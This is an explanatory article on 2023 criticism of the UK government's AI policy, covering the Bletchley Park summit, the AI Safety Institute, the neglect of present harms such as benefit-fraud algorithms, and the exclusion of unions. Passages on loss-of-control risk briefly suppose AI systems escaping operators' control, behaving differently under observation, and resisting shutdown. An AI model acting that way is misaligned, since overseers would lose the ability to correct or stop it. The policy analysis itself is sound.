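# Criticism in 2023 of the UK government's focus on existential AI risk

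## What the government did in 2023 and who objected

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government centred Britain's artificial intelligence (AI) policy on the most extreme dangers of advanced AI. Between April and November it created a £100 million taskforce to study the most capable AI models, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent testing body, the AI Safety Institute. Unions, rights groups, academics and some AI companies objected that ministers were preoccupied with speculative catastrophes while AI was already harming people.

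In this dispute, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe, such as one in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Extinction risk refers only to the first of these. Present harms are damage from AI already in use, such as a biased loan decision, a dismissal triggered by an algorithm, or surveillance. Frontier AI is the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so the models it covers change over time. In November 2023 it meant GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, and its equivalents.

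Sunak shared responsibility for the policy with Michelle Donelan, who led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology except for part of the spring and summer, when Chloe Smith held the post. Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in the department, was responsible for AI. The senior official was Emran Mian, listed as director general for digital technologies and telecoms in the transcript of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Sunak also relied on three people who were neither ministers nor career officials in that department. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce. Matt Clifford, the head of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, prepared the summit as the Prime Minister's representatives.

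### From the white paper to the summit

On 29 March Donelan presented to Parliament the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a formal statement of intended policy. Ministers proposed no new law at first. Existing regulators would each apply five principles in their own sector: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest decisions. A legal duty on regulators to have regard to these principles might follow. At this stage, most of the government's examples of risk were immediate rather than existential: deepfake pornography, lending software that offers different terms by race or gender, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity.

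The government mentioned existential risk in the white paper in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risks across the economy. It described existential risks from artificial general intelligence (a system with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) and AI's risks to biosecurity as "high impact but low probability". It added that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

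On 24 April Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, listed safety as one aim among several. The taskforce was also to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities, speed the adoption of foundation models across the economy, and fund infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, and Clifford advised them while they looked for a chair.

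A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models. In a joint statement, published by the government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", and the executives agreed to work with the taskforce. Two days later, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The government's account, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), is mostly about growth and Britain's standing in science and technology.

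On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called in a one-sentence statement for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of all three companies that Sunak had met six days before. Sunak reposted the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully".

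In June, Rishi Sunak announced the AI summit. He wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. He had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey. The taskforce's focus had by then shifted towards safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gives its task for the coming months as safety research ahead of the summit, though ministers still spoke of seizing opportunities. Hogarth accepted conditions on his private interests, including the sale of his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for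 making them safe. The AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

Clifford and Black took up their posts on 10 August. Black had been a deputy national security adviser and Britain's chief negotiator, or "sherpa", for the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. Clifford already chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of speculative science. The UK government said that hardly anyone from the private sector had held a diplomatic role like this.

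On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) attributed the change to growing risk at the frontier: a model approaching human skill at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattack, and one that improves at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. Neither example is existential on its face. Hogarth reported that the department had one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants when he arrived, and that eleven weeks later his research team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Clifford was vice-chair of the advisory board, which also included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, other national security officials, a practising family doctor, and AI researchers such as Bengio. The taskforce's outside partners included the Center for AI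 Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

Sunak set out his case in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He announced the AI Safety Institute, declined to "rush to regulate", and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one that assesses climate science. At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and to build policies in response.

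On the summit's second day, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth remaining as chair. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test models before and after release for everything from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Companies at the summit voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before launch. Sunak said that binding requirements would probably be necessary, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*.

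### What was on the agenda at Bletchley Park

The summit's published scope was broader than human extinction, which much of the dispute treats as its subject, but narrower than AI safety as a whole. The UK government named two categories of frontier risk in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event. These were misuse, where a model helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack or interfere with critical systems, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts as its builders intended. Most of these risks are not existential. For example, a model that helped a gang shut down a hospital's computers could cause deaths without threatening humanity's survival. Loss of control is the most directly connected with extinction, but a system could escape its operators' control and do only limited damage.

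The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the participants' discussions. Britain published these notes as host, not as a statement of its own policy. The summary of a session on loss of control, led by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, states, "Current models do not present an existential risk." It adds that nobody knew whether developers could ever build a system able to substantially evade human control, but that the evidence did not rule out an existential threat from future models. Participants in the session on misuse judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons.

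Sunak covered both kinds of danger in one speech. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes him at length, listing chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and only then, as the most unlikely case, the loss of human control to a "super intelligence". He said this last risk was nothing to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never arise. But he also repeated the extinction statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which LBC put in its headline, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics*. It is therefore inaccurate to call Bletchley a summit about extinction, but the Prime Minister's own words gave people reason to describe it that way.

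The government left most present harms to existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's domestic policy, which it considered better suited to address them. In Britain, that meant the white paper and other work across government. The government wrote in the introduction that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or the prospect of mass automation. It also capped attendance at around 100 people to keep the discussion focused.

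The programme that the government published on 16 October, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), brought back some of these subjects. Four of the first day's eight roundtables were about what governments, companies and scientists should do. The other four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the "integration of frontier AI into society". That last session covered election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality, but its description did not mention jobs or automation. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session, and its summary uses "existential" in yet another sense, for a threat that AI poses to democracy, civil rights and equality. In the closing chair's statement, the UK government recorded substantive discussion of such wider effects but called only misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly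 pressing".

### The objectors and their three objections

The critics came from industry, academia, unions and campaign groups. Computer Weekly reported that those at a Royal Society event on the eve of Sunak's speech included Ben Brooks of Stability AI, Gina Neff, who directed a centre on technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch. Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union complained that workers and unions were absent from the summit. On 30 October the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated an open letter to Sunak. Tech Monitor reported that many people in the technology industry also had complaints. Even Gill (2023), who thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting to lead, called the run-up to the summit turbulent in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit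 is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank.

Critics made three objections, though few made all of them. The first was that talk of extinction drew attention, money and law-making away from the harms AI was already doing. The second was that ministers had given AI companies a say while shutting out the workers and communities who live with those harms, and the unions and other civil society groups that speak for them. The third was that the agenda served either the interests of the leading AI companies or the beliefs of a network of effective altruists, whose influence on Sunak some critics thought decisive. The complaint about companies is one of regulatory capture, in which public rules are bent to suit the firms they are meant to govern. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and part of it prioritises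 existential risk from AI.

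## The objection that extinction talk displaced present harms

Some critics denied that AI posed an existential risk. When the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, replied that there was no such threat and no evidence for one. His comment is in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of responses for journalists. If he was right, ministers wasted whatever time they gave to the subject. But anyone who thinks there is even a small chance of extinction has no reason to accept this version of the objection.

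A more defensible version of the objection grants that the danger may be real. *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, by Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at the automated-decisions watchdog AlgorithmWatch, accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks from AI, even speculative ones, but objected to how much weight Britain gave them. On this view, AI already harms people in ways that researchers have documented and often know how to reduce. Governments can only do so much at once, so by concentrating on frontier risks, ministers left people exposed to harms they could have prevented. This last causal claim is the hardest to establish. Critics described three ways the focus on frontier risks might have had this effect, through attention, the definition of safety, and delay.

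### Attention, definition and delay

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued in the same collection as Sharkey that talk of machines outgrowing their makers drew attention from real risks to imagined ones. She thought the scenario unrealistic and noted that it came increasingly from large technology companies. She said it also shifted attention from the people who build and deploy AI to AI itself, as though the software should be held accountable. She called this "a very dangerous distraction" because governments were drafting their first rules for AI. Her point about accountability applies better to the one-sentence extinction statement than to the summit, where misuse by people made up half of the published scope and companies agreed to let governments test their models.

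Marsh made a related point about power in response to Donelan, who had justified the summit's focus by saying that nobody in the global discussion had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. He said that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risk, and that journalists found the topic irresistible. He wanted governments to act as a counterweight on behalf of people who have little power to challenge what AI does to them. His examples included welfare claimants, Kenyan workers who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre could worsen drought. He also contrasted the €113 million technology companies spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds in the field spends on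 advocacy. These figures are only a rough illustration of the imbalance, because they are for Brussels rather than London and compare a whole industry with a single fund.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that writing rules for theoretical risks used up effort that could go into laws against current dangers. The peer-reviewed article *AI and the falling sky* extends this reasoning to existential risk itself and argues that anyone who ranks dangers by their size must also compare AI with other threats to humanity and count the benefits AI might bring.

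Attention to extinction risk does not have to reduce attention to present harms, however. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, an article by a critic of the summit, describes a surge of conferences, public panels and union motions on AI's everyday effects, all in response to the talk of extinction. The article also credits Donelan's department with publicly recognising a wider range of harms. Researchers have since tested whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about another.

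After the summit, Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that ministers had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. He argued that the government was in effect ignoring a decade of research on technical and policy remedies for the harms of existing systems. The definition of safety helps determine which experts a government invites and what a safety institute measures. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had already urged readers to focus on today's problems, which they called "real and here now".

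The government limited the summit by type of system as well as by type of harm. Its discussion paper for the event, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, covered only general-purpose models and left out powerful narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Programs that rank job applicants or score benefit claims are also narrow, so the paper did not cover them, however much harm they did.

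Many of the harms described in Amrit Swali's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) come from systems of this narrow kind. Swali, then at the international affairs think tank Chatham House, cited recruitment tools that recommended fewer women for jobs and predictive models that missed liver disease more often in women than in men. She pointed out that the summit programme referred to global inequality but never to gender. She wanted ministers to see that women bear particular risks within the frontier agenda, for example when criminals use AI to produce deepfakes and sexual harassment, or when a biological weapon affects fertility. She did not ask them to drop that agenda.

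The narrow definition of safety had broadened by the end of the summit. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, observed in the same set of comments as Mittelstadt that the Bletchley Declaration extended "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. Discrimination also had a place in British policy outside safety, because the white paper of March 2023 listed fairness as a separate principle. Mittelstadt's complaint is most persuasive on resources. The taskforce had £100 million and a growing research team, while regulators had no legal duty to apply the fairness principle.

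Michael Birtwistle, associate director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, gave the most detailed account of what remained undone in his evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October (*Large language models*, 2023, transcript). He said the government was relying on existing regulators, but Britain has none for recruitment or employment, or for central government's administration of benefits and tax. He called the proposed duty to have regard to the principles "very minimalistic" and said some regulators privately doubted it would change their decisions. He warned that even if ministers published a bill the next day, it would take months or years to come into force, and businesses would meanwhile come to depend on the technology, making it harder to regulate. The institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* also says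 that seeking redress is too costly for many of the people affected, and proposes that the government consider an AI ombudsman.

Birtwistle told the website PoliticsHome that the summit was largely about "models that don't exist yet". Mittelstadt argued that ministers should not use frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating the well-established harms of current systems.

The timing weakens the simplest version of this argument. The gaps that Birtwistle listed were in the white paper, which ministers published two months before the extinction statement, when their chief worry was that regulation would hold back innovation. He did not blame the gaps on talk of extinction. The biggest, he said, was that few regulators had powers over the companies that develop foundation models. In 2023 the government was writing rules for neither present nor future models, so it was not putting one ahead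 of the other. It first made a case for binding rules on future general-purpose models in its later response to the white paper consultation, and it continued to leave other uses of AI to existing regulators, with extra money for their technical skills.

Ministers were moving towards weaker rules on automated decisions. *We've had dangerous AI with us for decades*, Susannah Copson's article for City AM, argued that a data protection bill then before Parliament would remove legal safeguards and make it normal for organisations to make decisions about people with little human involvement. The government had parliamentary time to loosen the rules, so a lack of time does not explain its failure to tighten them. This suggests that a preference for light regulation did more than distraction to leave present harms unaddressed. Mittelstadt's word "excuse" is consistent with that explanation, since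 a government can point to its work on catastrophe to look serious about AI while deregulating elsewhere.

### Objections from the right and from business

Some of the first people to object were close to the government. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, was interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. On 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, he wrote to Chloe Smith, then the Secretary of State, and warned her against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). He recommended practical measures that were already under way, including the Online Safety Bill and a standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. He strongly supported the white paper.

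A contributor to ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative Party members, also argued that unemployment and inequality deserved the attention instead, calling the summit's focus on existential risk a waste of time and a subject for philosophers, not policymakers. Mittelstadt wanted hard regulation, but the contributor admired Britain's decentralised approach and regretted that Sunak had missed an opportunity to promote it abroad. Critics on the left and right thus shared an objection to the focus but not a view of what should replace it. The contributor also dismissed the agenda as science fiction, while accepting that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons, both of which were risks on the agenda.

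Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* that global frontier risks should not distract from bias and misinformation at home. He asked the government to publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a cross-party Lords committee led by another Conservative, Baroness Stowell, later found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should turn to near-term risks and economic opportunities. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* quotes Stowell warning ministers about exaggerated predictions of an AI apocalypse.

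The PoliticsHome article also reported a study by Global Counsel, a firm that advises companies on politics and regulation. The study found that political, business and academic figures in Britain and elsewhere were highly critical of the government for putting frontier AI and existential risk ahead of near-term problems such as bias and misinformation. According to Network Readiness Index's *Understanding Public Perception* (2023), between July and September 2023 Global Counsel interviewed experts and opinion formers, surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,000 people each in Britain, the United States and Germany, and convened a citizens' jury in Britain.

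The criticism appears to come from the interviews rather than the surveys, and Global Counsel's note on method does not give the number of people interviewed. The study is therefore good evidence that unease had spread well beyond campaign groups, but not of how widespread it was. The fieldwork also ended before the government published its summit programme of 16 October, which included a session on AI in society. The survey results were consistent with the interviews. The public's main worries about generative AI were unemployment, misinformation and privacy.

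### The algorithms that flag benefit claims

The critics were concerned about harms such as those alleged at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits. Copson cited the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which had accused the department of using secretive and discriminatory algorithms that affect people's access to housing, benefits and help with council tax.

One of these systems checks requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who cannot manage that long can ask for an advance, which the department later deducts from their benefit. The department trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict which requests are fraudulent. The model scores each new request, and an official reviews those with high scores before deciding whether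 to pay.

If the model misses a fraud, taxpayers lose money. If it flags an honest request, someone who asked for help early because they are short of money must wait while an official checks their case. The model can also wrongly flag people in some groups more often than in others. If investigators once looked harder at a particular group, they will have found more fraud in it, and a model trained on their records may treat being in that group as a warning sign.

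Much of this was public before the summit. In July 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the department was using the advances model and piloting four others to detect fraud in Universal Credit. It also found that the department had only limited ability to test for unfair effects on groups protected by equality law.

In December 2024 the Guardian reported the results of such a test, an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information law. In February 2024 officials had found statistically significant disparities in whom the model selected, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department did not disclose which ages or nationalities fared worse, and it had not tested for race or sex. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination, because a person always made the final decision. That safeguard stops the model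 from refusing a payment by itself. But officials review the cases that the model sends them, so their judgement cannot correct an imbalance in whom it selects.

In 2024, Big Brother Watch obtained figures on a separate system for housing benefit. Although the system may have done better than random checks, about two-thirds of the claims it marked as high risk over three years proved to be legitimate, so some 200,000 people were investigated needlessly.

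Neither system counts as frontier AI, and Birtwistle had told the Lords that no regulator covered the administration of benefits. Campaigners and auditors uncovered the problems through ordinary means such as freedom of information requests. The example supports the critics' claim that serious harms lay outside the summit's scope. It gives weaker support to the claim that talk of extinction displaced them, because the department was already using the model for advances in 2022, so the summit agenda could at most have delayed a remedy.

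### Hiring, monitoring and job losses

Unions complained more specifically about AI at work. Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), told PoliticsHome that AI was already influencing how people work, who gets hired and who gets fired. Employers use software to screen applications, allocate shifts, track output and identify people for discipline or dismissal. An employee can rarely refuse to deal with such a system the way a customer might, and can lose their income if it makes an error.

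The City AM article argued that most people will encounter AI at work, and that Sunak had overlooked the workplace in his announcements before the summit, just as officials had left jobs out of the session on AI in society. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, attended the summit and told Scientific American that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers, the workers who prepare the material that models learn from.

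The public shared some of this concern. In a Savanta poll before the summit, reported by PoliticsHome, 70 per cent of respondents were worried about AI's effect on employment prospects, and 73 per cent were worried about crime and online safety.

Unlike the harms of algorithmic management, such as biased hiring software, mass unemployment was still a forecast in 2023. The ConservativeHome contributor cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk in Europe and the United States, but predicted that the technology would create new work, as the motor industry did after it destroyed the carriage trade. The City AM author reported research in which automation led to better work and a net gain in jobs if employers actively managed the change. Critics who told ministers to put concrete harms before speculation had a strong case on hiring and dismissal, but on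 unemployment they were asking the government to prepare for one uncertain future rather than another. Data on jobs since 2023 can help in judging that choice.

### Whether tackling present harms prepares for future ones

Several critics argued that ministers did not have to choose between present harms and existential risk. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Safeguarding AI* (2023) argued that regulating present harms is the best preparation for any existential risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, Brauner and Chan likewise thought that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction, though as AI safety researchers they wanted both discussed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong, and that people working on practical problems could intervene at each of these "checkpoints"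 without making extinction a global priority.

The government's own analysis lends this some support. In a paper on possible futures for AI, the government reasoned that a system could threaten humanity's existence only if it outpaced the measures against it, gained control over critical systems and avoided being switched off. A law that kept unreliable software out of power grids and hospitals would make gaining such control less likely, whatever lawmakers thought about extinction.

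For misuse, the claim holds where future attacks are larger versions of present ones. Measures against today's fraud, deepfakes and hacking should also help against better-equipped criminals. Rules on how banks or employers use AI would help much less, because they don't cover most attackers. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, who gave evidence alongside Birtwistle, told the Lords that anyone at home can use these models and that many are free to download, which limits what regulators can do. Duties on the companies that develop the models would do more to prevent misuse, and Birtwistle had asked for those partly because of present harms such as discrimination. Marsh saw that work on future risks could also help with present harms. If governments could test models before release, they could use that access to check for ordinary harms too. But the two kinds of risk need different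 tests. An audit for bias will not show whether a chatbot can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and finding out requires specialists in biology and security.

Loss of control has less in common with present harms. Regulators who could already demand records, investigate incidents and order a company to withdraw a product would be better placed to deal with a system that stopped obeying its operators. But the benefits model only assigns scores to claims, so nobody examining it would need to ask whether it behaves differently under observation or resists being switched off. Research on discrimination does not answer those questions. Checkpoints also help only if people have time to use them. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, thought human-level AI was not imminent and was more concerned about misinformation and bias. He still told the Science Media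 Centre that planning for much more powerful systems should begin at once, because international agreements on dangers such as disease and nuclear war take a long time to negotiate.

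## The objection that unions and civil society were shut out

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, the TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group published their open letter to Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The letter combined the critics' complaint about present harms with a complaint about the guest list. The TUC has 48 member unions with a total of 5.5 million members. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

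### The open letter

The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They objected that the event was closed, focused too much on remote existential risks, and could let the companies that build frontier systems shape the rules for those systems. They pointed instead to present harms, such as dismissal by algorithm and predictive policing, and complained that a few large technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

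They asked that the communities most exposed to harm, and people with a wide range of expertise, have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley Park and in the work that followed. They did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit or to drop frontier risks. They also did not say what would count as equal, such as how many places there should be or who would choose the representatives.

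The letter came too late to change the guest list, but it followed months of lobbying. Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the social enterprise Promising Trouble, wrote on 7 October in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023) that civil society groups had worked over the summer to make the summit broader and more transparent. By then, she wrote, it was clear that they had failed. She noted that the government's first press release about the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from academia or civil society.

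The coordinators stressed different concerns. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had not yet been given a say and that the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". Abby Burke, a policy manager at Open Rights Group, was more concerned about the state's own use of AI. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, she said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Her point is serious because the government hosted the summit while also operating systems such as the one that flags benefit claims.

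It is unclear how many organisations signed. In its press release, the TUC first attributed the letter to more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners", and then to more than 100 civil society organisations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* and UNI Global Union, an international union federation, both repeated the second description. But the signatories included individuals, among them Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, who had warned ministers about existential narratives in June. Open Rights Group's phrase "over 100 signatories" is the safest description. Sources also disagree about whether the Alan Turing Institute signed. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists it as a signatory, whereas the coordinators said only that individuals associated with it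 had signed.

The range of signatories is more informative than the total. British unions such as Unite, Unison and Prospect signed, as did Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and the Open Data Institute. So did the main American and European union federations and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories. These memberships overlap, and a federation's signature is weak evidence of what its members thought of a British summit. Still, the coalition was much broader than the few specialists who usually comment on AI policy. The letter also drew media attention, with 49 entries in eight days in the campaign's press log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023). These include the BBC's main evening news programmes, although several are copies of the same agency story.

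### The case for including affected people

One argument for including unions and civil society is that people subject to an AI system often know things about it that its developers do not. For example, if a warehouse's software counts the time a worker spends helping a colleague as idle time, the workers know why the productivity score is wrong, but the developer sees only the score. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor in October that a summit built around frontier developers rested on the assumption that governments and companies could understand the harms by themselves.

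A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether hiring software made a single mistake or routinely marks down people like her, but a union or campaign group can compare hundreds of cases. In written evidence to the Commons science committee, Connected by Data therefore asked for regulation that recognises AI's effects on groups as well as individuals. It wanted affected people to have a right to participate in developing and governing AI, and organisations that represent them to have the power to act on their behalf.

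Warehouse workers have no special insight into biological weapons or cyberattacks, so their knowledge was most relevant to the Bletchley Park session on integrating frontier AI into society. In Progress' *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit*, Hannah O'Rourke, a former director of the think tank Labour Together, made a broader case for including workers. She argued that the organisations that adopt AI shape its development as much as inventors do, so the people working in them should help decide how it is governed.

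The other part of the argument concerns legitimacy. Coldicutt described AI safety as primarily an issue of power and influence, because whoever sets the rules for AI will gain a great deal of power. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Jeni Tennison and Tim Davies of Connected by Data argued that decisions about AI at work and in communities should include everyone, not only a privileged few. Unlike the argument from knowledge, the argument from legitimacy applies to frontier risks as much as to present harms. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the people it might kill have a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, whether or not they understand the engineering.

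One reply is that ministers from elected governments already speak for the public, while campaign groups are unelected. Unions can answer this better than most charities because their members choose their leaders. Another reply is that the summit made no binding rules. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Bletchley Declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations. Neither reply explains why companies were there. Ministers meeting alone could have relied on their own mandates, but once they had invited businesses, which have no democratic mandate, they could not consistently leave out unions for lacking one.

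O'Rourke also worried that the civil society groups that did attend would struggle to be heard. She contrasted the combined market value of five of the companies, $6.55 trillion, with the Alan Turing Institute's annual income of £51 million. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because market value and yearly income measure different things. She also cited more relevant evidence from the research group Rootcause, which analysed about 1,000 articles on AI in traditional media and found no civil society voice among the 25 people and organisations that journalists quoted most.

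### Who was on the guest list

For most of October, outsiders could not check who would attend the summit. The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, repeatedly asked Donelan's department for the guest list. Officials replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far in advance, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. Burke objected that withholding the list also hid the technology companies' influence. The update log for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) shows that officials added the list on 31 October, the day after the open letter and the day before the summit.

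Governments often have diplomatic reasons for keeping an attendee list secret, and in this case China's attendance was uncertain for months. Yet companies were free to confirm their own places. More than a week before the summit, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that the chip designer Graphcore had confirmed it was invited and the head of the London company Faculty had confirmed he was going. The secrecy mattered chiefly because it stopped critics from pointing out who was missing while officials still had time to invite them.

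The UK government's final list had 120 entries besides Britain itself: 46 under "academia and civil society", 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. The 46 are very different bodies, and the table puts each in one group. Universities, their departments and independent academic institutes come first, followed by funders, national academies and publicly funded research bodies. The table sorts the rest by their main work. Rights and accountability groups focus on fairness, rights or the public's say over technology, while existential-risk groups focus on catastrophic or extreme risks, including those from advanced AI.

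| Group | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 19 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Institute for Advanced Study, Liverpool John Moores, Mila, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Stanford, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, California (Berkeley), Oxford, Southern California, Virginia |
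| Funders, academies and public research bodies | 8 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Responsible AI UK, Royal Society, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Rights and accountability groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Collective Intelligence Project, Mozilla Foundation |
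| Existential-risk groups | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Think tanks and others | 6 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Cohere for AI, Partnership on AI, RAND Corporation, Real ML |

Some of these placements are debatable. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of work on AI risk, and two small companies on the industry list, Apollo Research and Conjecture, specialised in AI safety. Adding all three to the existential-risk groups would make nine, against seven rights and accountability groups. Counting the universities could make either group larger, because the government listed organisations rather than people and their researchers held a variety of views. Under any reasonable classification, ministers invited people who worked on present harms as well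 as people who worked on extinction.

The organisers invited no trade union from any country. They also did not invite the letter's other two coordinators, as well as Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and Amnesty International. Of the seven rights and accountability groups they did invite, only the Ada Lovelace Institute is British, and it is a research body rather than a membership organisation or a campaign. The organisations that had spent years challenging British employers, police forces and benefit officials over their use of algorithms were therefore almost entirely absent. This supports the signatories' wording, "selective and limited", better than the stronger claim that civil society had no part in the summit.

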